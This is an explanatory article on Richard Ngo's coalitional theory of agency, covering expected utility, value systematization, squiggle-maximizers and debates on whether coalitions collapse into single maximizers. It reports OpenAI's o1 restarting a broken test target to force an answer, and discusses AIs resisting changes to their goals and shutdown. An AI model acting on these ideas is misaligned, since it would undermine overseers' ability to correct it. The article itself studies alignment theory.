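# Richard Ngo on coalitional agency and a scale-free theory of intelligent agency

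## The argument that AI will pursue one simple goal, and Ngo's first reply

Richard Ngo is a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. He worked on alignment at DeepMind and then on governance at OpenAI, where, according to 80,000 Hours, he focused on the development and deployment of very advanced AI. He later became an independent researcher. In posts from 2024 and 2025, he asks what an intelligent agent is made of. Ngo thinks agents are better understood as coalitions of subagents, which are parts that can sensibly be described as having their own beliefs and goals. This differs from a common view in economics and in writing on AI risk, which is that an ideal agent maximizes a single goal. His idea began as a reply to an argument about what goals advanced AI will end up with, and he developed it into a broader theory in 2025.

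### Expected utility and coherence

An expected utility maximizer is an agent whose beliefs are probabilities and whose goals are given by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Suppose it can have $40 for certain, or a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Its utilities are 0 for nothing, 6 for $40 and 10 for $100. The ticket's average utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the agent takes the $40, even though the ticket pays $50 on average. This can happen because utility need not rise in proportion to money.

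John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent acts as if it were maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences among gambles obey four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
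- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: for any third gamble C and any probability p above zero, the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers the mixture pA + (1 − p)C to the mixture pB + (1 − p)C.

Independence means that mixing the same third option, at the same probability, into two gambles must not change which one the agent prefers. Suppose the agent above has a one-in-ten chance of getting whichever prize it picks, and gets nothing otherwise. A chance at the $40 is now worth 0.6 and a chance at the ticket 0.5, so the agent still prefers the $40. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gives up this axiom, for reasons discussed later.

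The usual reason given for expecting real agents to obey these axioms is a family of coherence arguments, which try to show that an agent that breaks the axioms will accept trades that leave it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. If it has an apple, it will pay a cent to swap it for a cherry, another cent to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get its apple back. Writers on AI risk, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicted from such cases that increasingly capable AI systems would look more and more like expected utility maximizers, because a capable AI has reason to stop wasting resources like this and its developers have reason to train the waste away.

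The theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function values, though. A maximizer might value human flourishing in all its detail, or a quiet life that uses very little electricity. Showing that a maximizer would be dangerous takes more argument, and Yudkowsky (2024) supplies some of it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He argues that an AI content with enough expected utility is unstable, because building a full maximizer to serve it would also give it enough. He adds that a utility function over the AI's whole model of the world is simpler than one that is also bounded in space, time and effort. So if training produces a messy utility function with a hundred pieces, at least one piece is probably unbounded, and the AI can always do a little better by using a little more energy.

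He also gives a plainer version of the argument, in which training on harder and harder problems selects for tenacity. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which found during a security test that its target was broken, then restarted the target in a way that made it output the answer. This is good evidence of persistence within a task, but much weaker evidence of a goal that lasts beyond it.

### The drift towards squiggles

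In July 2024, Ngo began a series of three posts on the forum LessWrong by reconstructing Yudkowsky's argument that AI will by default become a squiggle-maximizer, a hypothetical AI that fills the universe with a simple pattern of no value to anyone else. Ngo translated the argument into terms that made sense to him, but he did not endorse it or claim that Yudkowsky would endorse his version.

The argument starts from the idea that understanding a subject means compressing it into a few principles that explain many separate facts, as the laws of motion explain both falling stones and orbiting planets. A more intelligent mind therefore holds its knowledge in a more compressed form. It must also represent its goals using the same concepts, so simplifying the concepts will tend to simplify the goals.

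Ngo says that very simple goals are decomposable and broad in scope. A goal is decomposable when an agent can score a state of the world by scoring its small parts separately and adding up the results. It is broad when it applies everywhere and at all times. Wanting one's home town to thrive for the next century is neither broad nor decomposable. Someone has to specify the town, the period and what thriving is, and the town's parts can't be scored separately, because the value of a school depends on whether there are any children. Wanting as many copies as possible of a certain pattern requires only a description of the pattern, and the best outcome under that goal is a universe made of copies.

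Ngo compares this with hedonic utilitarianism, the moral theory on which pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad. People usually arrive at it by looking for one thing that explains all their ordinary attachments, such as those to honesty, friends and fairness. The resulting goal is to maximise the sum of pleasure minus suffering over all moments of experience, wherever and whenever they occur. Taken literally, it favours filling the universe with the smallest systems capable of feeling pleasure, which many people would find about as bleak as a universe full of squiggles. So in at least one case, reflection has led people from a rich set of values most of the way to a tiling goal. An AI that went through the same process from a different starting point could end up with the goal of repeating a pattern that means nothing to humans.

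Ngo had named this process "value systematization" in a 2023 post. An agent comes to treat its many values as special cases of a few simpler ones, much as a scientist treats many observations as cases of one law. In *ricraz's Shortform*, a running thread under his forum name, he connects it to the way low-level heuristics might combine into agents that pursue long-range goals. On this argument, well-designed rewards would not be enough to prevent this drift toward simpler values, because a system that understands it is in training can earn the reward whatever its ultimate goals are.

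Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Ngo had stressed the wrong part. He wrote that the important point is that the squiggles have no value "even from a very cosmopolitan and embracing perspective". They need not be small or simple, and could be giant mechanical clocks. He thought smallness was only a reasonable guess, because an agent that scores a point per object gets the most points by making each object as small as still counts. When asked for a number, in an exchange included in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he gave odds of perhaps 1:3 against a misaligned superintelligence primarily valuing tiny squiggles, and said this could be off by an order of magnitude or two. He also said he would not be shocked if such an AI's goals were far more complicated than human ones.

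Yudkowsky's argument requires only that an AI's goals become worthless to everyone else, not that they become simple, so refuting the claim that AIs tend toward simpler goals would not refute his argument.

### Simplifying goals and keeping them

In his second post, Ngo repairs the argument before questioning its conclusion. Heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use. In principle, all of chemistry follows from the Standard Model of particle physics, but even a superintelligence would save time by storing the facts of chemistry instead of deriving them each time. Ngo therefore replaces compression with "systematicity", the extent to which a mind stores its representations in a hierarchy, so that it could rederive those at the bottom from simple ones at the top. For example, a park ranger who learns evolutionary theory keeps what she knows about the animals in her park, but now has a structure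 to fit it into and can predict more about animals she has not met. Ngo admits that he has no rigorous case that intelligence pushes minds toward systematicity, and relies on an analogy with well-run organizations, which have few competing power blocs.

Readers on LessWrong raised a harder problem. One of them, sunwillrise, argued that Ngo had confused simplifying the representation of a goal with simplifying the goal itself. An AI whose goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10 may realize, as it gets smarter, that it only has to pick an even number. The description is shorter, but the AI still wants what it wanted before. Another reader, rif a. sauros, pointed out that dogs seem to have more complex goals than paramecia, and humans more complex goals than dogs, which is the opposite of the predicted trend.

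Ngo answered sunwillrise with a case in which the old goal no longer makes sense once beliefs change. Someone who believes the earth is flat wants to reach its edge. To keep that goal after learning the truth, she would have to maintain an entire imaginary physics in which the edge exists. It is far simpler to decide that she had wanted all along to go into space or reach the poles. This is a good answer for goals built on concepts that turn out to be badly wrong. Ngo himself says the pressure to change the goal is weaker for concepts that are only a bit untidy, such as "air", and for even numbers there seems to be none.

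Ngo has two further reasons to think that goals get systematized along with beliefs. First, the line between them is blurry, since having a goal is close to believing that achieving it would be good. Second, an agent with many conflicting goals and no way to resolve the conflicts will struggle to act coherently. If it pursues its goals hard, it will keep running into edge cases. It can settle these one by one, which adds more and more complexity, or it can find a principle that settles them. Moral philosophers face the same choice. Ngo notes that deontologists tend to add qualifications to their theories, while utilitarians tend to accept the strange conclusions.

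Humans might stop the process before it reaches squiggles, using tools such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), but many people who fear squiggle-maximizers doubt this. Ngo relies more on the AIs themselves to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with almost any goal have a reason to protect that goal, because a future self that wants something else will not pursue it. An AI that cares about its present goals should therefore resist having them simplified away, even if resisting makes it less capable, and this reason does not weaken as the AI gets smarter. Ngo acknowledges that the argument counts mainly against squiggle-maximization and much less against other misaligned goals. Given Yudkowsky's comment, this is a significant concession.

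An agent can't simply preserve its goals either, because goals consist of concepts and learning changes concepts. In *Coalitional agency*, the last post of the series, Ngo (2024) gives the example of a medieval theist whose highest goal is for his soul to reach heaven. As he becomes smarter, he realizes that there are no souls and no heaven. He could drop the goal, or adapt it into something like avoiding torture while alive. If he kept it fixed, he would have to base everything he did on ever more convoluted hypotheticals about a world in which God exists. A real agent should be somewhat conservative about its goals and somewhat inclined to systematize them, and Ngo wants a way to reason about how to balance the two.

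### The coalitional frame

His proposal is to treat the balance as a negotiation. The "coalitional frame" consists of three assumptions, none of which he regards as obvious.

The boldest assumption is that an agent's goals behave like subagents, each with some awareness of its situation and interests of its own, including survival. The obvious objection is that researchers still dispute how far whole AI systems have such awareness, so attributing it to their parts is hard to justify. Ngo replies that inner conflict in humans is hard to describe without attributing awareness to parts of the mind, and that patterns found in one type of agent often recur in others and at other scales. He finds the assumption plausible for large subagents, such as those the size of a worldview, and less plausible the smaller the subagent. The reply from human experience depends on the analogy between humans and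 AIs, which is part of what is in dispute.

Ngo next assumes that the agent also has a higher-level goal of systematizing its goals, and that bargaining between this goal and the ordinary ones shapes how the ordinary ones develop. One might object that a neural network can't influence how its goals develop, since the training algorithm changes it regardless of what those goals are. Ngo accepts that this is true for now but expects models to influence their own training in the long run.

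The remaining assumption concerns outside incentives. Ngo supposes that they do not dominate the agent's behaviour, but that they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. It is unclear what would make an agreement inside a mind binding, since nobody enforces it. A later, wiser self will feel strong pressure to break a burdensome promise that an earlier self made in ignorance, and the earlier self was usually not clever enough to foresee whether the promise would hold. Ngo tentatively appeals to symmetry. If I break my past self's commitments, I have little reason to expect my future self to keep mine, and every version of me benefits from a habit of self-trust. Many agents might converge on keeping their word for that reason. He presents this as something to investigate, and the frame depends on it, because without binding agreements an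 early goal has no way to keep its share of influence.

If the assumptions hold, goals change over time, but how they change depends heavily on where they started. An unsophisticated subagent that gained influence early can keep real influence even alongside much cleverer ones, just as childhood goals still have some influence on an adult. Ngo sees the same pattern in the United States, which formed as a coalition of states and has weighed their rights against the benefits of central power ever since. He also finds a clue in updateless decision theory, which is designed so that agents who follow it would not want to replace it. The main principle of some versions is close to "respect your past selves".

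Ngo expects Yudkowsky to object that this no longer holds for minds much smarter than humans. He answers that greater intelligence makes more mutually beneficial bargains possible, and that an agent with far greater resources needs very little of them to honour a past self's wishes. He hopes that AIs will treat humans the same way, but warns against wishful thinking. That warning is justified. Two months later, Yudkowsky argued in *The Sun is big* that an agent needs a reason to give something up, however small. He wrote that leaving Earth its sunlight would take less than a billionth of a superintelligence's income, but that Bernard Arnault, with $170 billion, will not give a stranger the equivalent $77. Humans lack the claim that a past self has on the agent that grew out of it, unless some part of the AI already cares about them.

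That condition affects both of the consequences Ngo draws for alignment. AIs may resist becoming squiggle-maximizers, provided their ordinary goals have enough bargaining power. The squiggle-maximizer is then the limiting case, in which the drive to systematize can overrule everything else. Human oversight may also be useful even where an AI could defeat it. If one subagent is aligned with humans and could easily warn them about the others, that possibility gives it more bargaining power within the AI, even if it never warns anyone.

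In *Coalitional agency* Ngo calls the picture "speculative and vague", and it has no formal model. Drawing on the economist Robin Hanson's work on how organizations decay, he also sees a practical danger that if every subagent weighs in on every decision, the divisions of labour that keep an agent competent will erode. In a comment under the post, he reports that Garrabrant persuaded him that he was using "conservatism" for two separate ideas. He mainly meant that an agent owes something to the interests of agents that already exist, but he was also using the word for the idea that large agents grow by merging smaller ones.

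Ngo also used the idea of a coalition for groups larger than a single mind. His *Reframing AGI threat models*, also from 2024, describes misaligned coalitions of humans and AIs, so people and the systems working with them can be a single threat.

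## Ngo's 2025 proposal for a theory of agents made of agents

In March 2025, shortly after leaving OpenAI, Ngo published *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*. His earlier posts were about how the goals of a single mind develop. In this one he wants a theory of intelligent agency, meaning a mathematical framework that covers both how an agent understands the world and how it influences it. He wants the theory to be scale-free, meaning that it applies to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries alike. Coalitional agency is his sketch of such a theory, in which agents consist of subagents that cooperate and compete, those subagents consist of smaller ones, and so on.

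Ngo expects the theory to be scale-free because he sees many similarities between agents at different levels. A reader objected in a comment on the post that natural selection works differently at different levels. The parts of one animal survive or die together, so they have a strong incentive to cooperate, while the members of a community can prosper at each other's expense. Developers also mostly train AI models one at a time, which might make the single model a special level. The similarities Ngo lists don't resolve this objection, because agents at two levels can be alike and still face different incentives.

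Ngo traces the idea to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* (1986), which describes a mind as a large collection of simpler agents. A closer forerunner is *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) by Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group. Kulveit wants a formalism in which agents at every level are the same type of mathematical object, and he knows of none. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract wouldn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. Ngo prefers the term "coalitional" to "hierarchical" because coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions, whereas a theory with three layers that do different jobs would be hierarchical but not scale-free.

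### What expected utility leaves out

Ngo thinks expected utility works well for one-off choices between fixed options. His complaints concern agents that learn.

Expected utility theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, but real agents build both from concepts that can change as they learn. For example, its axioms don't determine what a medieval theist should want once he stops believing in souls.

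Agents also often act on heuristics that they learned by trial and error. A baby learns that crying brings an adult long before it understands why. Ngo thinks reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to them, describes this better than a choice based on beliefs and goals. A defender of expected utility could point out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem only requires an agent to act as if it were maximizing something, but the theorem doesn't explain how an agent comes to act that way, and Ngo wants an explanation. He doesn't expect one from theories of deep learning or reinforcement learning, where he thinks progress has been slow because the subjects are so broad.

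### Active inference

He looks instead to active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which goals are predictions so firm that the agent acts to make them true. It grew out of predictive coding, which models the brain as a hierarchy. The lowest level predicts sensory input, each level above predicts the one below it, and higher levels represent more abstract things. Predictions travel down the hierarchy and errors travel up. For example, some pictures look like meaningless blotches until someone mentions a dog in them, after which the viewer can't stop seeing it. On this account, the expectation of a dog travels down the hierarchy until the lower levels match it to shapes in the picture.

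Kulveit explained the step from perception to action in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Suppose you predict that you will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but your hand is empty. You can remove the error by giving up the prediction or by picking up the cup. Evolution has made some predictions almost impossible to give up, such as the prediction of a normal body temperature, so a cold person has to act. Other predictions come from experience, and someone who has learned to expect a jacket on her back in cold weather will pick one up on the way out.

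Kulveit told Filan that neuroscientists largely accept that the brain predicts its inputs, but that extending this idea to action is more controversial. He compared the unfinished mathematics to physics in the 1920s.

Active inference includes expected utility maximization as a special case. It represents an agent's goals as a probability distribution P over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes the agent wants. The agent scores an action by the average of log P(o) over the outcomes o that might follow, plus a term for what it expects to learn. Without the learning term, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, where the utility of o is log P(o).

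For example, suppose P assigns 0.70 to being warm, 0.29 to being cool and 0.01 to freezing. The base-10 logarithms are about −0.15, −0.54 and −2. Walking home will certainly leave the agent cool, for a score of −0.54. Waiting for an unreliable bus gives it an even chance of being warm or freezing, which averages about −1.08, so the agent walks.

Ngo finds no adequate account of conflict between goals inside one agent. Economists can describe two maximizers bargaining or playing a game, but as far as he knows, nobody has described the goals of a single active inference agent doing the same. He thinks this matters because the biggest obstacle to one goal is often another goal. A goal that can learn from experience will therefore learn to avoid or win such conflicts, as seems to happen in people. A theory that assumes harmony within agents and strategic behavior only between them also treats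 one level as special, so it can't be scale-free.

### Starting from maximizers

One of Ngo's two routes to coalitional agency starts by asking what a group of expected utility maximizers would become if they formed a coalition. The standard answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved a theorem about this in 1955. Suppose each member maximizes expected utility, the group does too, and they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that whenever every member finds gamble A at least as good as gamble B, so does the group. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

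U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with no weight below zero.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so the members would have to agree on them.

Ngo's example is Alice and Bob, who each value every extra cake as much as the last. If there are ten cakes and Alice gets *a* of them, the group's utility is w₁a + w₂(10 − a), where w₁ is Alice's weight and w₂ is Bob's. This is highest when whoever has the larger weight gets all ten cakes. If the weights are equal, every split gives the same total, so the group is indifferent, and the smallest bribe could lead it to give all the cakes to one person.

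A maximizer can't strictly prefer tossing a coin for the cakes to both of the toss's outcomes, even if the toss looks fairer. The utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes, which can't exceed both. A maximizer can still like gambling. If its utility is the square of its money, it prefers an even chance of $0 or $2 (utility 2) to a certain $1 (utility 1), but it would rather have the $2 outright (utility 4). Ngo originally wrote that Alice and Bob could at least agree on a coin toss between two maximizers. He corrected the passage after noticing that Harsanyi's theorem requires a single weighted sum, not a lottery over several.

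He concludes that a merged maximizer cannot keep respecting Alice and Bob separately. Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom for a similar reason. He thinks rational agents should be able to lock in values like fairness by agreement.

A reader replied that agents with linear utility would not object. They care only about the average number of cakes they get, so they would agree in advance to spend everything on whichever of them turns out to have the cheaper cakes. Suppose they have $100, and one agent's cakes will cost $4 each and the other's $5, with each agent equally likely to have the cheaper ones. If they split the money evenly, each gets 12.5 cakes if its cakes cost $4 and 10 if they cost $5, an average of 11.25. If all the money goes to the agent with the cheaper cakes, each has an even chance of 25 cakes or none, an average of 12.5. When each extra cake is worth less to an agent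 than the last, maximizing an ordinary weighted sum of their utilities would divide the cakes anyway.

Ngo accepted all of this but objected that bargaining may be less than ideal. Alice and Bob each have a reason to lie about how hard it is to supply them with cake. (He says they would exaggerate the difficulty. That could help while they negotiate the weights, but once the cakes go to whoever is easier to supply, they would gain by understating it.) Whoever learns that they will get no more cake has a reason to leave the coalition. And one of Alice's friends could offer the coalition cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would draw Bob's resources towards her.

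These are better objections than the original example, but they concern honesty and enforcement, which economists already study using expected utility maximizers. The open question is whether such problems should change our idea of a rational group. Another reader argued that they shouldn't, because any other kind of merger leaves both parties worse off than they could have been.

### Agreeing on how to decide

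Ngo instead proposes that the coalition be an incentive-compatible decision procedure, in which each participant does best by being honest and following the rules. His main example is "I cut, you choose". If Alice cuts a cake into two pieces she values equally, she gets half by her own measure whichever piece Bob takes, and Bob gets at least half by his.

This works less well if Alice knows Bob's tastes. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, she likes both equally, and he cares only about chocolate. She can cut off a piece with slightly more than half the chocolate and no vanilla. Bob will take it, leaving her almost three quarters of the cake. The procedure still guarantees each a fair share, but Alice does better by exploiting what she knows than by cutting honestly.

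Ngo lists other simple procedures. Each subagent could have sole charge of one type of decision, or the coalition could pick a subagent at random to make each decision. The subagents could vote between two options, or one subagent could choose another to decide. A coalition could also use different procedures for different types of decision. All of these give subagents a kind of control that carries over to problems nobody foresaw.

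That is also why he wants subagents to bargain over procedures instead of outcomes. Bargaining theory usually produces an answer to one problem. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. To settle a whole future this way, the parties would have to agree in advance on what to do in every possible situation. Ngo suggests applying the same solutions to the choice of a procedure, though he knows of little work on this. He compares four forms that a coalition could take:

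| Form | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Complete plan for every foreseen situation | Leaves no possible gain unused | Fails on new problems |
| Expected utility maximizer | Obeys the axioms | Inflexible, and members can't build it without knowing each other's utilities |
| Decision procedure | Flexible, and members can build it | Members can game it, and its behaviour is hard to predict |
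| Incentive-compatible decision procedure | Flexible, buildable and stable when members act strategically | Hard to design and to reason about |

One critic pointed out that incentive compatibility is a weak requirement. By what economists call the revelation principle, any procedure can become incentive-compatible if we add a machine that asks each member what it wants and then plays that member's best strategy on its behalf, so that nobody gains by lying to the machine. A partial answer is that the members have to trust the machine, and Ngo's coalitions lack trust. But requiring only incentive compatibility still allows a huge range of possible agents. The critic also accused Ngo of confusing procedures with outcomes, since a market can sometimes reach the outcome that maximizes a weighted sum without anyone computing the sum.

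Ngo acknowledges that this route also leaves a gap. The members have beliefs and goals, but the procedure only turns their inputs into a decision, so the coalition isn't yet an agent by Kulveit's test.

### Starting from active inference

The other route starts with an active inference agent and changes how its parts interact. Ngo defines a subagent here as a roughly self-consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. Depending on how strict the standard of consistency is, a subagent can be as small as someone's beliefs and desires about a single object or as large as a whole ideology, with stricter standards giving smaller subagents. Ngo doesn't think of them as fully separate, since they share many facts and experiences.

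When subagents make conflicting predictions, the usual method is to average them, giving more weight to more confident subagents. This gives subagents a reason to exaggerate. If one subagent thinks the chance of rain is 60% and expects another with equal weight to report 20%, it can bring the average to 60% by reporting 100%.

Ngo would use a prediction market instead. If a share that pays $1 if it rains costs 20 cents, a subagent that thinks the chance of rain is 60% will buy it, which raises the price. Subagents can specialize in what they know best, and they profit by removing inconsistencies. If shares in "rain" cost 60 cents and shares in "no rain" cost 50, a trader can sell one of each for $1.10 and will have to pay out only $1. Garrabrant induction, a theory of reasoning under limited computing power, models beliefs as prices in such a market.

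Actions need a different mechanism because a trader can profit from predicting one part of a complicated plan, but making the plan succeed requires coordinating all of it. Ngo says he is confused by active inference's rule for choosing plans. He suspects it encourages subagents to overstate the value of their plans, because only the highest-rated plan gets carried out.

Ngo prefers an auction, following work by Abram Demski and others on bounded inductive agents. Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Suppose a subagent expects its plan to earn 6 and a rival bids 7. The subagent could win by bidding 8, but it would expect to lose 2. A subagent that does this repeatedly runs out of money and stops winning. But the rule doesn't make bids fully honest. If the rival bids only 4, the subagent does better by bidding just over 4 than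 by bidding 6. One reader also suggested that a subagent might overbid to mislead the others and gain more later, and Ngo has no model that rules this out.

Neither of these mechanisms can settle which values to use in judging plans. A market on whether it will rain can pay out once the weather is known, but no event settles a dispute about what is good. Ngo therefore turns to voting, and to Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's proposal of a moral parliament, in which delegates for different moral views vote on what to do. Newberry and Ord suggest drawing one ballot at random, so that an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. The drawn ballot alone decides the outcome, so without side deals each voter does best by naming its real favourite. Because the result is random, the method also avoids Arrow's theorem, which shows that no ordinary method of ranking three or more options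 by vote can meet a short list of fairness conditions.

Random ballots also encourage compromise. Suppose one subagent with 60% of the votes wants a career and another with 40% wants a family. Each values its favourite at 10 and the other's at 0, so a random ballot gives them expected values of 6 and 4. If a part-time job is worth 8 to each, both gain by agreeing to vote for it. Ngo expects repeated deals of this kind to build coalitions within coalitions. He told a reader that the winning goal would probably be one that most subagents could understand. The vote also produces probabilities over outcomes, which is how active inference represents goals, so the agent can judge a plan by how far its results differ from those probabilities.

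Ngo notes that bargaining makes random ballots vulnerable to threats. Suppose the subagent with a 40% chance of having its ballot drawn threatens to vote for something that the other values at −20. Without a deal, the larger subagent now expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 instead of 6, so it will accept a much worse compromise. Bargaining is supposed to build coalitions, but it also gives subagents a reason to take extreme positions, and the voting part of the design no longer meets Ngo's own standard of honesty.

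### The coalitional agency hypothesis

Ngo's central conjecture, the coalitional agency hypothesis, is that the two routes lead to similar results. He thinks that maximizers bargaining ideally over how to make decisions would in many cases settle on something like his modified version of active inference. The coalition's beliefs would then be market prices, and its goals would be the result of the vote. Having both would make it an agent like its members, as Kulveit's test requires.

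Ngo cites Andrew Critch's work on negotiable reinforcement learning as support. Critch studied how one system should serve several maximizers with different beliefs, and found that an efficient system shifts influence towards those whose beliefs predict events better. It multiplies each maximizer's weight by the probability that maximizer gave to what then happened. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and put the chance of rain at 80% and 20% respectively, Alice will have four times Bob's weight after it rains. Both accept this in advance because each expects their own predictions to be better. Ngo takes this result as evidence that bargaining leads to something like a prediction market.

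Critch's result is evidence for one of Ngo's three mechanisms, since nothing in it leads to auctions or random ballots. Critch's system also maximizes a weighted sum at each moment, though the weights change, so it is closer to Harsanyi's group than to a parliament. Nobody has proved that the routes converge, or stated the conditions under which they would. Ngo calls the work "vague and tentative". He later wrote that coalitional agency needs much more mathematics to become a meaningful theory, and suggested asking which coalitional structures subagents would converge on, and under what conditions.

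### Uses and later versions

Ngo plans to start with the mathematics, then search a neural network's weights and activations for the patterns of interaction that the theory predicts between subagents. Collin Burns and colleagues did something similar in 2022 when they used the rules of probability to look for beliefs inside language models. Ngo would next map which subagents drive which behaviour. He imagines that the largest subagents might account for 80% of the variation in an AI's choices, and their parts for 80% of the remainder, or 96% in all. Developers could then watch for unusual patterns of activity, including signs of lying. He admits that small subagents could still combine in surprising ways that such monitoring would miss.

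One reader doubted that present networks have such a tidy structure and expected "kludgy messes". Another replied that if powerful agents converge on it, some trace should already be visible in language models. Ngo said he was still working on the mathematics, and would do so even if the later steps failed. *Aligning what?*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists his post among work on systems above and below the level of a single AI, and estimates that five to ten people work in the area full time.

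Ngo has since applied the idea to relations between humans and AIs. He proposes an ideal he calls "fractal empowerment", in which more capable agents increase the power of less capable ones, especially those they came from. He prefers this to having them promote the weaker agents' welfare, because a conqueror can more easily claim to be promoting welfare. In a later post, he argued that if the principles of agency are scale-free, evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment.

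*irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking*, a post written under Ngo's mentorship, takes up his complaint that active inference lacks inner conflict. In its example, a student who wants to feel successful would apply only to a university that is sure to accept her, but she also doesn't want to look like a loser to a friend, so she applies to a better one. The two conflicting goals together bring her closer to real success than the first would alone. A commenter objected that active inference fixes only an agent's deepest preferences, such as for a normal body temperature, and lets the rest change. No formal model or experiment yet supports the proposal that conflict makes agents more rational.

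## Does a coalition turn into a single maximizer?

Subagents that want every available gain may all do best by agreeing to act as one expected utility maximizer. A coalition would then be only a stage before becoming a single agent. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued both sides.

### Committees and contracts

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth described an agent made up of two committee members who share a pizza. One wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and they accept a swap only if neither objects. They will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But if they have a pepperoni pizza, they won't swap it for a mushroom one, or the reverse, even if offered a penny to switch. An indifferent agent would take the penny, so they aren't indifferent between the two, and no utility function over pizzas describes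 their choices.

Such preferences are incomplete, which violates one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Still, nobody can drain the committee's money through a cycle of trades, because it accepts no trade that leaves either member worse off. Wentworth argued that a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles.

Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, whose response to an offer depends on who owns what. Suppose Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, the market will accept some offers of peppers in exchange for mushrooms that it would refuse if Bob owned nearly everything, even at the same prices. Wentworth thought human minds probably work similarly, which would explain why people seem to have parts that negotiate with each other.

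Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed, and recounts the argument in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). Suppose one offer would take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms, while another would give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second, so the market refuses both. Soares replied that capable traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each with one more than they started with.

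They could also manage without the side payment. If they are equally likely to get an offer that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or the same offer with their roles swapped, they can agree beforehand to accept either one. Soares granted that they can't work out how to share such gains from their utility functions alone, because the two functions have no common scale. They also need some idea of what each considers fair. By Soares's account, Wentworth partly gave way but still held that a theory of how living things actually behave may need committees, since a pancreas doesn't make side deals.

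Later in 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell reversed the original conclusion in a follow-up called *Why Not Subagents?* Their argument is that subagents with incomplete preferences can gain by signing contracts, and that the contracts fill the gaps. Suppose Alice and Bob have a mushroom pizza and expect one offer to swap it, with an even chance that the offer is pepperoni or anchovy. Their utilities are:

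| Pizza | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 6 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 6 |

If each has a veto, they refuse both offers and get 2 each. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each expects ½ × 6 + ½ × 1 = 3.5. From then on they behave like a single agent that maximizes the sum of their utilities.

Sometimes the contract needs a random element. If the chance of a pepperoni offer is 90%, Bob expects only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 from accepting everything, so he won't sign. But they could agree to always accept anchovy, and to accept pepperoni only if a die shows 1 or 2. Alice then expects 3.1 and Bob 2.1, so both sign. A maximizer could follow the same policy. If it counts Bob's utility four times as much as Alice's, mushroom and pepperoni both score 10, so it can leave that choice to a die, and it always accepts anchovy because anchovy scores 25.

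All this assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's utilities and can put probabilities on the offers. It also assumes that the contract holds once an offer arrives, even though Bob would rather keep the mushroom pizza when the pepperoni is offered.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the result depends on the committee keeping what it has unless it prefers the alternative. A committee could instead compare whole plans and reject only those that some other plan beats for both members. With even odds, it would reject the plan of refusing everything. It could still choose either to accept everything or to accept only pepperoni, which gives Alice 4 and Bob 1.5, without preferring one plan to the other. Its preferences would stay incomplete, but it would not pass up a certain gain.

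Wentworth objected that Thornley's counterexamples use small decision trees, which leave out most of the trades a real agent might face. But a later formal treatment, which made no assumption about the size of the tree, found that an agent choosing this way may still lose out through false beliefs, but not through gaps in its preferences.

The answer matters for Thornley's proposal to train AI systems to have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so that they have no reason to resist. If such gaps in preference tend to close, the training might not last.

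The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a committee can randomize among plans and settles on a Pareto-optimal one, that plan maximizes some weighted sum of its members' utilities. The committee will therefore look like a maximizer in any one situation it foresaw. Under Thornley's reply, it can still use different weights next time.

### Geometric rationality

Garrabrant drops a different axiom, independence. In what he calls geometric rationality, a coalition ranks gambles by the geometric average, over its subagents, of their expected utilities. For subagents with utilities u₁ to uₙ, none of them negative, and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, a gamble L scores

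G(L) = E[u₁]^w₁ × E[u₂]^w₂ × … × E[uₙ]^wₙ

where E[u₁] is the average utility that the first subagent expects from L. With two subagents of equal weight, G is the square root of the product of their expected utilities.

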